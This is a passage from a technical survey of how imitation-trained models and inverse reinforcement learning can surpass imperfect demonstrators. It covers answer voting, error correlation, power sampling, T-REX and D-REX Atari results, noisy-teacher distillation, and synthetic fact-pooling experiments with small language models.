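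The difficulty largely disappears when the learner may give two answers and is scored on the better one. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that, with a single answer, the number of examples needed to come within ε of an imperfect demonstrator's score can grow as 1/ε². With two or more answers it grows only as 1/ε, since the learner can return both leading answers without finding out which is more common. Two answers also loosen the plurality limit, because the right answer can be the second most common. Someone must still recognise which of the two is right.

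### Averages of numerical estimates

For numerical estimates, suppose that person i's error on a question is b + uᵢ. Here b is a bias that everyone shares, and uᵢ is an individual error that averages zero over many questions, with variance s². The individual errors of any two people have correlation c. The error of an average of k people is then b plus the average of their individual errors. The variance of that average contains k terms equal to s², one for each person, and k(k − 1) terms equal to c·s², one for each ordered pair of people:

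(1/k²) · [k·s² + k(k − 1)·c·s²] = s² · (c + (1 − c)/k)

Adding the square of the bias gives the mean squared error of the average:

b² + s² · (c + (1 − c)/k)

Only the part divided by k shrinks as more people join. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) for b = 0 and s = 10.

| Correlation c | 1 person | 10 people | 100 people | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
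| 0 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.7 |

If people's errors are unbiased and have correlation c, averaging cannot reduce the typical error below √c times that of one person, however many people are included. Averaging can therefore halve the error only if the correlation is below 0.25. At a correlation of 0.3, if each person's typical error is 10, the average's typical error levels off near 5.5, so a single demonstrator with a typical error of 5 still beats the average.

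A shared bias raises the limit further. With b = 3 and a correlation of 0.3, the typical error levels off near 6.2. There is a bias if, for example, everyone underestimates every distance. Errors can also be correlated but average zero, as when everyone relies on the same out-of-date almanac, which is too high for some towns and too low for others. Adding a constant to every answer could remove the bias but not the correlated errors.

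Bay and Yearick express the same algebra as an effective number of independent samples, n/(1 + (n − 1)c), where n is the number of samples and c is the correlation between them. Survey statisticians have long used this correction for people from the same household. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/c, so at a correlation of 0.3, averaging an unlimited crowd helps only as much as averaging about 3.3 independent people.

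### Small gains over many steps

The gain on a single choice may be small, but many tasks consist of a long series of choices. If a chess player blunders on 2% of moves, independently of earlier ones, the chance of a 40-move game without a blunder is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. At 1% it is 67%, and at 0.5% it is 82%. The difference between blundering on 2% and 1% of moves is hard to notice move by move but substantial over whole games. A model can therefore outperform every expert over a whole task without ever making a better single move than they can, if it makes their good moves more consistently.

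This fits the chess results. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of low temperatures to large improvements in a small share of positions. In most positions several moves are adequate, so choosing more carefully among them changes little.

The same arithmetic applies to written reasoning. If each step of a 20-step solution is right 95% of the time, the whole solution is right 36% of the time. At 99% per step, this rises to 82%. A writer who notices and corrects mistakes would do better. Shared errors also compound. If greedy decoding removed every random blunder but the demonstrators' most common move was a blunder in 2% of positions, about 55% of 40-move games would still contain one. Consistency helps little when a task depends on a single idea that few demonstrators have.

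### When ways of pooling disagree

So far, "averaging" has covered several operations that can give different answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* proves that greedy decoding always produces the most likely complete answer if that answer has a probability above one half. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which can exceed 1. If the product is above one half, each token's probability must be too, so each token is the most likely at its step. In the earlier example about Californian cities, "Oakland" had a probability of only 40%, and greedy decoding missed it.

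Another method, called self-consistency, uses voting over complete answers. A program samples many solutions from the model, discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 samples raised the score of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school mathematics. The guide also reports that accuracy rises steadily with the number of votes, but Bahuguna's results show that it does not on many hard questions.

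Even the most likely complete text can contain an answer that loses such a vote. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and demonstrators reach it by five different methods, each with probability 8%. Another 25% take the same tempting shortcut, word for word, and get 20. The remaining 35% give scattered answers that average 35. A perfect search for the most likely complete text finds the shortcut and returns 20. A vote over final answers returns 12, because the five methods together account for 40% of the answers. Greedy decoding could return either answer, depending on how the solutions begin. The average of all the answers is about 22, which is wrong and may not match any demonstrator's answer.

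For quantities such as the weight of an ox, averaging works better than taking the most common guess, because almost everyone may give a different number and the most common one may only be a round number. But averaging can be disastrous for choices. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average of their paths runs into it. An imitative language model does not average numbers by default, because greedy decoding returns a likely string of digits. To get the benefit in the table above, the user has to sample many estimates and compute their mean.

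### Sharpening and power sampling

Several groups have tried to get closer to a model's most likely complete responses than lowering the temperature allows. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* calls this sharpening, which means shifting probability towards the responses that already score highest under the model, for example by their probability. Sharpening adds no information, but it can help because computing the probability of a given response is much easier than finding the most likely one.

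The researchers first sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest probability. This beat ordinary sampling at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task they tried, and greedy decoding for many of them. Voting over final answers generally gave larger gains. In some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew, partly because short responses tend to have higher probability and leave out useful reasoning. The researchers then trained models on the selected responses. One small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, improved on its original greedy accuracy by a relative 19% on competition mathematics but only 2% on grade-school problems.

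The distribution that Karan and Du approximate by rewriting answers is called the power distribution, because it raises each complete answer's probability to a power α. With α = 4, their method gave these scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, in *Reasoning with Sampling*:

| Test | Temperature 1 | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
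| Competition mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, which may be why power sampling did better on programming. On the mathematics test, lowering the temperature alone gave about three-quarters of the improvement. Getting the rest required power sampling, which generated nearly nine times as many tokens.

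The power distribution itself is a doubtful explanation for the rest. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that existing samplers do not reach that distribution with realistic amounts of computing. They compared a newer power sampler with a simple search that runs 16 attempts in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four most probable. On competition mathematics, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.6% with the sampler and 70.0% with the search, against 63.1% at low temperature. When they trained models to match the power distribution more closely, one model improved on the sampler's score, another did worse, and a third collapsed into very short answers.

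Training can also reduce the computation needed to get the gain. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B generate 16 candidate answers at a time and trained it, without an answer key, to favour those with more weight under the original model's power distribution. At temperature 1, its score on competition mathematics rose from 50.3% to 73.3%. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 raised the untrained model's score to 70.1% and the trained model's to 78.5%. A Llama model whose score barely changed at lower temperatures gained only about three points from a milder version of the training. The researchers caution that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under many kinds of training, including training with rewards unrelated to whether its answers are right.

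## Theory and experiments on inferring what demonstrators were trying to do

Low temperatures make a model more consistent at what its demonstrators do most often. A model can also outperform them by inferring what they were trying to achieve and pursuing it better. For example, someone watching a novice driver repeatedly drift toward the kerb and correct can tell that she wants to stay in her lane, and a more skilled driver with the same aim would not drift.

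The method first uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward from the demonstrations. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that earns as much of this estimated reward as possible. Researchers test the policy by comparing its true reward with that of the best demonstration. The reinforcement learning step goes beyond pure imitation, so the policy can take actions that no demonstrator took.

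Inferring the demonstrators' reward is hard because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for every action fits any behaviour, since it makes all behaviour optimal. A reward for doing exactly what the demonstrators did also fits perfectly, but a learner that pursues it reproduces all their mistakes. The learner therefore needs further information or assumptions to distinguish the demonstrators' mistakes from their aims.

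### Knowing which features are good

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a situation, such as a car's speed. Their algorithm does not need the weights. It finds a policy that collects the same average amount of each feature as the expert, so it earns almost the same reward whatever the weights are. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out in 2007 that such a policy is also almost as bad as the expert. They removed this upper limit by assuming that the designer knows, for each feature, whether more of it is better or worse. The sizes of the weights remain unknown, so their algorithm maximizes the learner's advantage over the expert in the worst case:

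v* = max_π min_w [ w · μ(π) − w · μ_E ]

Here μ(π) lists the average total of each feature that policy π collects, μ_E lists the expert's, and w is a set of nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The value v* cannot be negative because, for any fixed weights, some policy does at least as well as the expert, and by a theorem of von Neumann, v* is the same whether the weights or the policy are fixed first. Syed and Schapire prove that, with enough demonstrations, the learner's reward is very likely to be at least the expert's reward plus v*, minus a small error.

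Suppose an expert driver scores 0.5 for speed and 0.4 for safety, and another way of driving scores 0.6 for both. The second way is better by at least 0.1 however the two features are weighted. But if the designer is unsure whether speed is good, the list of features must include both speed and its negative. All the weight might then fall on the negative, which would make the faster driving worse. Syed and Schapire show that including every feature in both forms makes v* zero, so the learner can do no better than mimic the expert.

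They tested the algorithm on a simulated three-lane highway. One expert drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second, while the learner drove equally fast and had 0.5. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. The learner drove at medium speed and never hit a car or went onto the grass. It drove exactly the same way when it had no demonstrations, so the improvement over the bad expert came from the designer's knowledge and not from the expert's behaviour.

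### Learning a reward from rankings

Designers of complex tasks often cannot list the relevant features, let alone say which are good. It may be easier to say which of two performances was better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each moment of a demonstration. If the rewards add up to Rᵢ for demonstration i and Rⱼ for demonstration j, the method takes the probability that j is the better one to be

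exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

Totals of 1 and 2, for example, give a 73% probability that the second performance is better. Training adjusts the network to make the actual rankings as probable as possible. To get more training examples from a few demonstrations, the researchers compared short excerpts instead of whole performances.

Rankings help because they carry information about bad choices too. Suppose a demonstrator always chooses the best of three actions. A reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the other two explains the behaviour perfectly, even if one of the others is nearly as good and the other is disastrous. A ranking of all three shows which of those two is better. Under idealized assumptions, each random, correct comparison eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidate rewards, so about one in a thousand of them is left after ten comparisons.

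Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. The demonstrators were versions of a game-playing program saved at different points in its training, and the researchers hid the score from the reward network. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, T-REX scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. With novice human players as demonstrators, it significantly beat the best of them in three of five games.

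T-REX did not need perfect rankings. When paid workers compared videos of the programs' games, their rankings agreed with the true scores only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. It also worked on simulated robots when the researchers ranked demonstrations by the order in which the learning program had produced them, assuming the program had improved with practice.

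### Making rankings by adding noise

Most existing data has no rankings. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which produces them automatically. D-REX first trains a policy by pure imitation, then replaces some of that policy's actions with random ones, at several different rates. If the imitator is better than random, more noise should mean worse performance, so the resulting trajectories can be ranked by noise level. D-REX then learns a reward from this ranking, as T-REX does, and optimizes a new policy for it.

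The same paper gives a condition under which a policy trained on an estimated reward must beat the demonstrations:

J(π*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2e / (1 − γ)

J is the average total reward, π* is the best possible policy, and D is the set of demonstrations. Rewards are discounted, so each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. The estimated reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and e is its largest error in any situation. ε_Φ is the largest difference between the learned and best policies in the total of any feature.

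The proof bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Differences in the feature totals account for at most ε_Φ. The rest comes from errors in the estimate, which at worst is too low by e wherever the best policy goes and too high by e wherever the learned policy goes. Over a whole discounted run, each of these errors adds up to e/(1 − γ), and together they give the last term. If the demonstrations fall short of the best policy by more than this bound, the learned policy must outperform them.

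With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the error e by 2/(1 − γ) = 200. Suppose the best policy earns 10, the demonstrations average 7, ε_Φ is 0.5 and e is 0.01. The demonstrations fall short of the best policy by 3, which exceeds the bound of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so the theorem guarantees that the learned policy beats the average demonstration. If e were 0.02, the bound would be 4.5 and the theorem would no longer guarantee this.

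J(D) is the average over the demonstrations, so the guarantee is weaker than transcendence. The same proof covers the best demonstration if its reward replaces the average, but the condition is then harder to meet. In the example, a best demonstration that earns 8 falls short by only 2. The condition also becomes harder to meet as demonstrators get better, because they leave less room for improvement. Nobody can check it without knowing the true reward, since e covers every situation, including those that no demonstration reached.

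Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on seven Atari games and two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, with a partly trained program as the demonstrator.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Pure imitation | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 94.7 |
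| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 |
| Qbert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 426.5 | 1,122.5 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, while pure imitation usually stayed near the average. Its enormous score at Qbert came from a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points. Excluding Qbert, D-REX scored an average of 39% higher than the best demonstration in the Atari games.

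These figures make the methods look somewhat better than they are. For both T-REX and D-REX, the researchers trained three policies per task and reported the one with the highest true score, but a learner that does not know the true reward could not pick out that policy. The demonstrators were also weak, which left plenty of room for improvement. Still, several margins are large, and they show that a program can extrapolate from poor play to much better play without seeing the score.

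### Gains that come from exploration

A policy can also beat its demonstrators because the extra training happens to suit the task. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) let a learner play the game and gave it very short demonstrations, each a tenth of the expert's play before first losing a life. Their method adds up three rewards. The first is for behaving like the expert. The second is for curiosity, and is high when the game responds differently from what a model trained on the demonstrations predicts. The third is for reaching situations unlike those the learner has recently visited.

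In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the learner outscored the expert in all six Atari games, by a factor of 5.33 on average. When they removed the reward for behaving like the expert, the factor was still 4.71. With only that reward, the learner averaged 0.37 times the expert's score. Most of the gain therefore came from seeking novelty, which raises the score in many video games because a player who makes progress keeps reaching new scenes. The researchers acknowledge that their method relies on this match between novelty and the true score. Its advantage over other methods was smaller on simulated robots.

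The theorem shows that, over many episodes, a theoretical version of the method gets close to the best possible trade-off between resembling the expert and satisfying curiosity, up to an error that depends on the quality of the demonstrations. This trade-off is a different quantity from the true score, and it is only a conjecture that it produces better-than-expert performance. The theorem also does not cover the version tested in the experiments.

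### When a shared mistake looks like a goal

Optimizing a wrong reward can leave a policy worse than its demonstrators. D-REX scored −9.5 at Pong, while the demonstrations averaged 3.7. T-REX scored 0 at Hero, where the best demonstration earned 13,235 points, and it did worse than the best demonstration in one of two tests with a simulated four-legged robot. At Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favoured long games without a clear winner rather than winning, though it still beat the poor players it had learned from.

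A habit that all demonstrators share is especially likely to cause such errors. Suppose a demonstrator generally plays well but, in certain situations with five available actions, chooses a harmful one 80% of the time. D-REX adds noise to the demonstrator's play and ranks the less noisy performances higher. When random actions replace half of the demonstrator's actions, the harmful one appears 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of the time, and when they replace all of them, it appears 20% of the time. The habit becomes rarer as noise increases, just as skilled actions do, so the ranking is evidence that the habit is part of the goal. Reinforcement learning could then raise its frequency from 80% to nearly 100%.

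Rankings based on real quality offer more protection, but only if better demonstrators make the mistake less often. If all demonstrators make it equally often, the ranking contains no information about it. If the better ones make it more often, perhaps because they all studied the same flawed textbook, the mistake looks like a cause of their success.

Statistical methods that choose the reward under which the observed behaviour is most probable have a similar weakness. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) explains that these methods tend to give a high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even when it is wrong. The paper's own method requires a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum. If the limit is 0.1, the method rules out every reward under which that demonstrator would fall short by more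 than 0.1. Adding demonstrators can rule out more rewards.

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about the remaining candidate rewards. Both bound how far the truly optimal behaviour can fall short when judged by one of these rewards. The bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their declared limits are low. It can also be small when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided the demonstrators are varied enough that each seriously wrong reward is ruled out by at least one of them. Both guarantees require accurate limits, because a limit that is too low can exclude the true reward and one that is too high excludes little.

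The main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move a traveller to another square. Each of the 20 demonstrators knew about one portal and acted as if the others did not exist. So wherever a portal was worth taking, 19 demonstrators missed it, and a vote among all 20 would have missed it too. When the reward was estimated from one demonstrator, the truly best route scored 0.389 below the best route under that estimate. With all 20 demonstrators, the gap was only 0.043. Under a standard statistical method, the gap barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

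A good estimate must have a small shortfall, but a small shortfall does not make an estimate useful. A reward that is the same everywhere has a shortfall of zero because it makes all routes equally good. Kim and colleagues therefore select one of the remaining rewards that most clearly favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be worse.

They also tried the method on a small language model, with five simulated demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made invalid calls to the rest. The trained model preferred a fully correct answer to one with at most a single error 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The standard method averaged 32%, worse than guessing. The experiment tested whether the model could recognise better answers, but the researchers did not train a model to write them.

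### Demonstrator identities and a few expert answers

Pan and colleagues' method needs no declared limits, because it infers each demonstrator's expertise from who took which actions. It alternates between scoring actions and estimating how often each demonstrator acts optimally, until the estimates settle. In the main experiments, an expert checked five actions to make sure the method had not labelled the mistakes as optimal, but checking one action worked about as well.

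The learner also had access to a simulated robot, so it could practise and refine the scores. In the hardest test, where on average only a tenth of the data was optimal, it earned 5,932 with a four-legged robot, compared with an average of 1,816 for the data and 5,542 for a standard imitation method trained only on the optimal actions. With three other robots, the learner also beat the data's average, but not the method trained only on optimal actions.

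The optimal actions all came from one fully trained policy, so the experiment shows that the method can find a skilled performer's actions among many mistakes. This is easier than surpassing the best behaviour in the data, and the method could not have separated out a mistake that the optimal policy itself made. The researchers also set the fraction of data to treat as optimal to its true value, which a user would not normally know. They prove that the learner recovers the optimal policy if the scores are exact and no policy can earn more by concentrating on a few high-scoring actions.

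### A short list of possible goals

Sometimes the learner can start from a limited set of possible rewards. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study questions with many acceptable answers, such as mathematics problems with millions of valid written solutions. Pure imitation means trying to learn how often a demonstrator would choose each solution, although a user needs only one correct solution. The researchers prove that pure imitation can fail even when the set of possible rewards is small.

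The number of examples their own method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, so going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles it. Halving the permitted error also doubles the number of examples if the demonstrator is always right, and can quadruple it if the demonstrator is imperfect. The theorem guarantees only that the learner's average score is at most slightly below the demonstrator's, so it does not show that the learner can outperform an imperfect demonstrator. Knowing that the correct reward is on a short list reduces the number of examples needed to match the demonstrator, but several rewards on the list may still fit the data.

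### Asking an imperfect expert for help

A learner can also ask an expert what to do in situations that the learner's own actions have led to. In on-policy distillation, a student model produces its own attempts, and a teacher model indicates at each step what it would have done. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse this method when the teacher is unreliable. They assume that the teacher follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise picks an action from a noise distribution. The goal is for the student to match the good policy, and so outperform the teacher it observes.

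Doing this from recorded demonstrations alone requires an extremely large number of them when tasks are long. If the teacher errs on 10% of steps, about 12% of 20-step demonstrations contain no errors, but only about one 100-step demonstration in 38,000 does. The data therefore hardly include the situations that the good policy would reach late in a task. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), where η is the teacher's error rate per step and H is the number of steps. At a 10% error rate, going from 100 steps to 200 multiplies the number needed by about 38,000. If the student can question the teacher during its own attempts, the number of attempts needed grows at most in proportion to H², so doubling the number of steps multiplies this upper bound by four.

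In experiments, the researchers had models add 31 numbers modulo 7 and solve grade-school mathematics problems. Their version of on-policy distillation did about as well as other methods with a reliable teacher and much better with a noisy one.

The H² result assumes that the student knows the noise rate and which mistakes the noise produces, so it can correct even for a mistake that the teacher makes most of the time. When the noise is unknown, the guarantee requires a good policy that always takes the same action in a given situation. The number of attempts grows as 1/(1 − η(1 + ρ))², where ρ is the highest probability that the noise gives to any single action. 1 − η(1 + ρ) equals (1 − η) − ηρ, the smallest possible lead of the right action over the most common wrong one. If the teacher makes one particular error 30% of the time and no others, the lead is 40 percentage points. At 60%, the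 lead is negative and the guarantee no longer holds, because the student cannot tell that the teacher's usual action is the mistake.

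## Experiments with simulated demonstrators

Sriraman and colleagues could measure how far a student surpassed its teacher because they had built the teacher. Researchers can test pure imitation the same way. They write programs that act as demonstrators and decide in advance what information each one has, so they can compare the trained model with the truth and with every demonstrator.

### A world of fictional facts

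Abreu and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments of this kind. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace the real names with invented ones. The resulting network has about 25,000 entities, such as people and places, and 54,500 facts that connect them. For example, Glimmerhold's place of death is Galadron Abyss. Since the names are invented, a model cannot have learned the facts beforehand.

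Each simulated demonstrator has its own copy of the network, in which some facts are false. The researchers make a fact false by replacing one of its two entities with another of the same type, so a false place of death is still a place. The program produces training text by picking an entity at random and writing one sentence for each fact about it in that demonstrator's copy.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on this text. They then gave it the beginning of each true fact, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is", and counted only an exact match as correct. The test uses the same sentence templates as the training text, which makes pooling easier than in real writing, where a model must first recognise that differently phrased sentences give the same answer.

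### Cancelling false facts

In the denoising experiment, every demonstrator knew the same share of the facts, and the program drew each demonstrator's errors independently. With 100 demonstrators who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%, as Proposition 1 predicts. The training text had 10 million paragraphs, or about 400 for each entity, with about four of those from each demonstrator.

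A demonstrator repeats the same false fact every time, so these errors differ from the random slips of Proposition 3. A perfect imitator of a single demonstrator would score 20% at any temperature. The gain comes entirely from disagreement between demonstrators, so it depends on how many there are. Suppose no two of them give the same wrong answer. With three demonstrators who each know 20% of the facts, the most common answer is right only 23% of the time, if ties are broken at random. With ten it is right 65% of the time, and with 100 it is almost always right.

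Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy model without any language. Each input x is a list of 100 random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and it belongs to one of ten classes. Every class has a score, which is a weighted sum of the 100 numbers, and the correct class is the one with the highest score:

y = argmax_c (W\*x)_c

W\* is the table of 1,000 true weights. Each of five simulated labellers uses a copy of W\* with independent random noise of standard deviation σ added to every weight. A linear classifier was trained on 10,000 inputs, each labelled by one labeller chosen at random. Accuracy was the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. The classifier beat the best labeller when the noise was large and the temperature was low. With little noise, the labellers agree on almost every input, so there are few errors to cancel.

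The toy model goes beyond the proofs in that no input occurs twice, so the classifier never receives conflicting labels for the same input. It must fit a single table of weights to all the labels, which averages the labellers' errors across similar inputs. If the classifier learned the exact average of the five tables, the noise in each weight would shrink by a factor of √5, to about 45% of one labeller's noise.

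### Demonstrators who keep to their field

To study selection, Abreu and colleagues gave the demonstrators different fields. An algorithm divided the network into 5,000 clusters of closely connected facts, about 11 in each, and each demonstrator was more accurate in some clusters than in others. A parameter α sets how far demonstrators keep to what they know. If a demonstrator is right about a fraction s of the facts in a cluster, it writes down each fact from that cluster with probability

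p = α · s + (1 − α)

At α = 0, a demonstrator writes down everything in its copy, true or false. At α = 1, how often it writes about a cluster is proportional to its accuracy on that cluster. The experiments used values of α from 0.8 to 1, with demonstrators who knew either 1% or 10% of all the facts. At both levels of knowledge, the model's accuracy rose with α and became almost perfect with enough demonstrators.

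To see how α affects the training text, suppose for simplicity that each demonstrator knows everything in its own field and nothing outside it. The table shows what share of the sentences about a typical fact are true.

| α | Demonstrators know 1% | Demonstrators know 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 92% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

At 1% knowledge and α = 0.8, only one sentence in 20 is true. Greedy decoding can still find the true answer because the false ones are random replacements that rarely coincide. The experiment therefore combines selection with denoising. It also needs many demonstrators to cover the facts. If each knows a random 1%, 100 demonstrators leave 37% of the facts that none of them knows, while 500 leave less than 1%.

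Abreu and colleagues present selection as a way to overcome misconceptions that non-specialists share, but their experiment does not test this because its false facts are random. If all the non-specialists in the simplified case gave the same wrong answer, specialists who each knew very little of the whole would be outvoted unless almost all the non-specialists gave no answer. For the truth to be the plurality answer, α would have to be above about 0.99 if each specialist knew 1% of the facts, or above about 0.89 if each knew 10%.

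### Errors that follow a rule

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared random errors with consistent ones by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, all the wrong solutions to the same type of problem followed the same false rule.

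He then measured the probability the model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one his error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%. The largest of his main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the false rules. Under greedy decoding, the corresponding models solved 52.8% and 35.5% of test problems.

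The 59% is a small gain over the training frequencies, even without lowering the temperature. Proposition 1 does not rule this out, because it assumes a learner that fits its data perfectly, and a real model may fail to memorize errors that it cannot predict. A model can learn a false rule as easily as the true one, so which one it favours depends on how often each appears in the training data. When the false rules supplied 60% of the solutions, the model favoured the wrong solution in 72% of comparisons, and when they supplied 80%, it did so in 90%. One false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a solution, was an exception and lost some probability. Three smaller models did not favour the truth on the main measure, even when the errors were random.

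### Questions that need two demonstrators

For skill generalization, Abreu and colleagues gave each demonstrator a single cluster and removed all false facts. They trained a larger model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 two-step facts, such as the award that a certain film's screenwriter received. Both steps of each two-step fact lay within one demonstrator's field. The test had about 65,000 two-step questions whose steps belonged to different fields, so no demonstrator could answer them.

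A lucky guess is enough to beat demonstrators who cannot answer at all, so the researchers compared the model with shortcuts that involve no reasoning, such as always naming the most common entity of the right type. This baseline scored 20%, while the model scored 34%. The model recalled single facts almost perfectly, so it had nearly all the knowledge it needed but usually failed to combine it.

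Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step training examples. This fits the simplicity argument only loosely, because the model showed no sudden switch from memorizing to composing, even though the full training set had 25,500 more two-step examples than there were single facts. The number of examples also can't grow indefinitely, since each demonstrator's own field contains a limited number of two-step facts.

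Writing the paragraphs of single facts in four styles, from a fixed template to florid encyclopedia entries, raised accuracy slightly, to 37%. Rewording the two-step examples made no difference.

Even a model with a perfect score would not have discovered a new skill, which Abreu and colleagues leave outside their framework. Every correct answer follows from two facts that demonstrators wrote down, so anyone who had read both paragraphs could answer correctly.

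### Writing out the middle step

Letting the model name the intermediate entity before answering produced the largest improvement, raising accuracy to over 60%. When asked which award the screenwriter of Glyndor Aetheralis received, the model first writes the screenwriter's name, which appears in one demonstrator's paragraphs. It then only has to continue as another demonstrator would when writing about that person's awards, so the task becomes one of selection.

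Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, proved a version of this for chains of variables. Suppose A influences B, and B influences C, but training examples show only neighbouring pairs. A model can then estimate the missing relationship through B:

P(C|A) = Σ_B P(C|B) · P(B|A)

For example, suppose A, B and C are each 0 or 1, B matches A 90% of the time, and C matches B 90% of the time. If A is 1, C is 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. In the idealized setting, a model that answers directly estimates this probability at 50%, because it has never seen A and C together. Writing down a value for B first brings the estimate closer to 82%.

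In another experiment, language models were trained on samples from networks of 100 variables, with only some of the variables shown in each sample. Intermediate reasoning steps helped only when the variables in each sample were close together in the network. Models that chose their own intermediate steps did about as well as models given the ideal ones. Specialists' writing has this local structure, and the entities that two specialists both mention can connect their knowledge.

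Written steps help an imitator less when one mistake corrupts all the steps after it. In Sriraman and colleagues' addition task, the noisy demonstrator had a 20% chance of making an error on each token, and every token after its first error was random. A model trained by plain imitation of this demonstrator learned nothing useful, even from over a million examples. In the knowledge graph, by contrast, a false fact about one person doesn't affect the facts about anyone else.

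### Why single facts pool more easily

When several demonstrators state the same fact, their sentences all train the model to give the same answer to the same question, so their evidence accumulates. But no training sentence states the answer to a two-step question that spans fields. To answer it directly, the model must find the intermediate entity internally and then use it to look up the second fact. Learning single facts does not teach it to do this.

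Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced the problem inside a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained it on symbolic facts and some two-step combinations of them. It could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had served as a second step in training. Otherwise it failed, even though it had learned both facts. The lower layers correctly found the entity linking the two facts. But while learning single facts, the upper layers had only needed to output the entity the lower layers found, so the upper layers never learned to look up anything further about it. Reusing the same layers for both steps largely solved the problem.

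This may explain why the model of Abreu and colleagues could answer some questions across fields. The model would be able to use a fact in new combinations if it had been the second step in one demonstrator's two-step examples, but not if it had appeared only by itself.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found an even sharper divide using invented biographies of 100,000 people. Some people appeared in two-step training text, which combined two facts, and others only in text that stated single facts. With the best of nine training formats, GPT-2 correctly answered 76% of new two-step questions about the first group and 1% about the second, although it recalled 82% of the second group's single facts.

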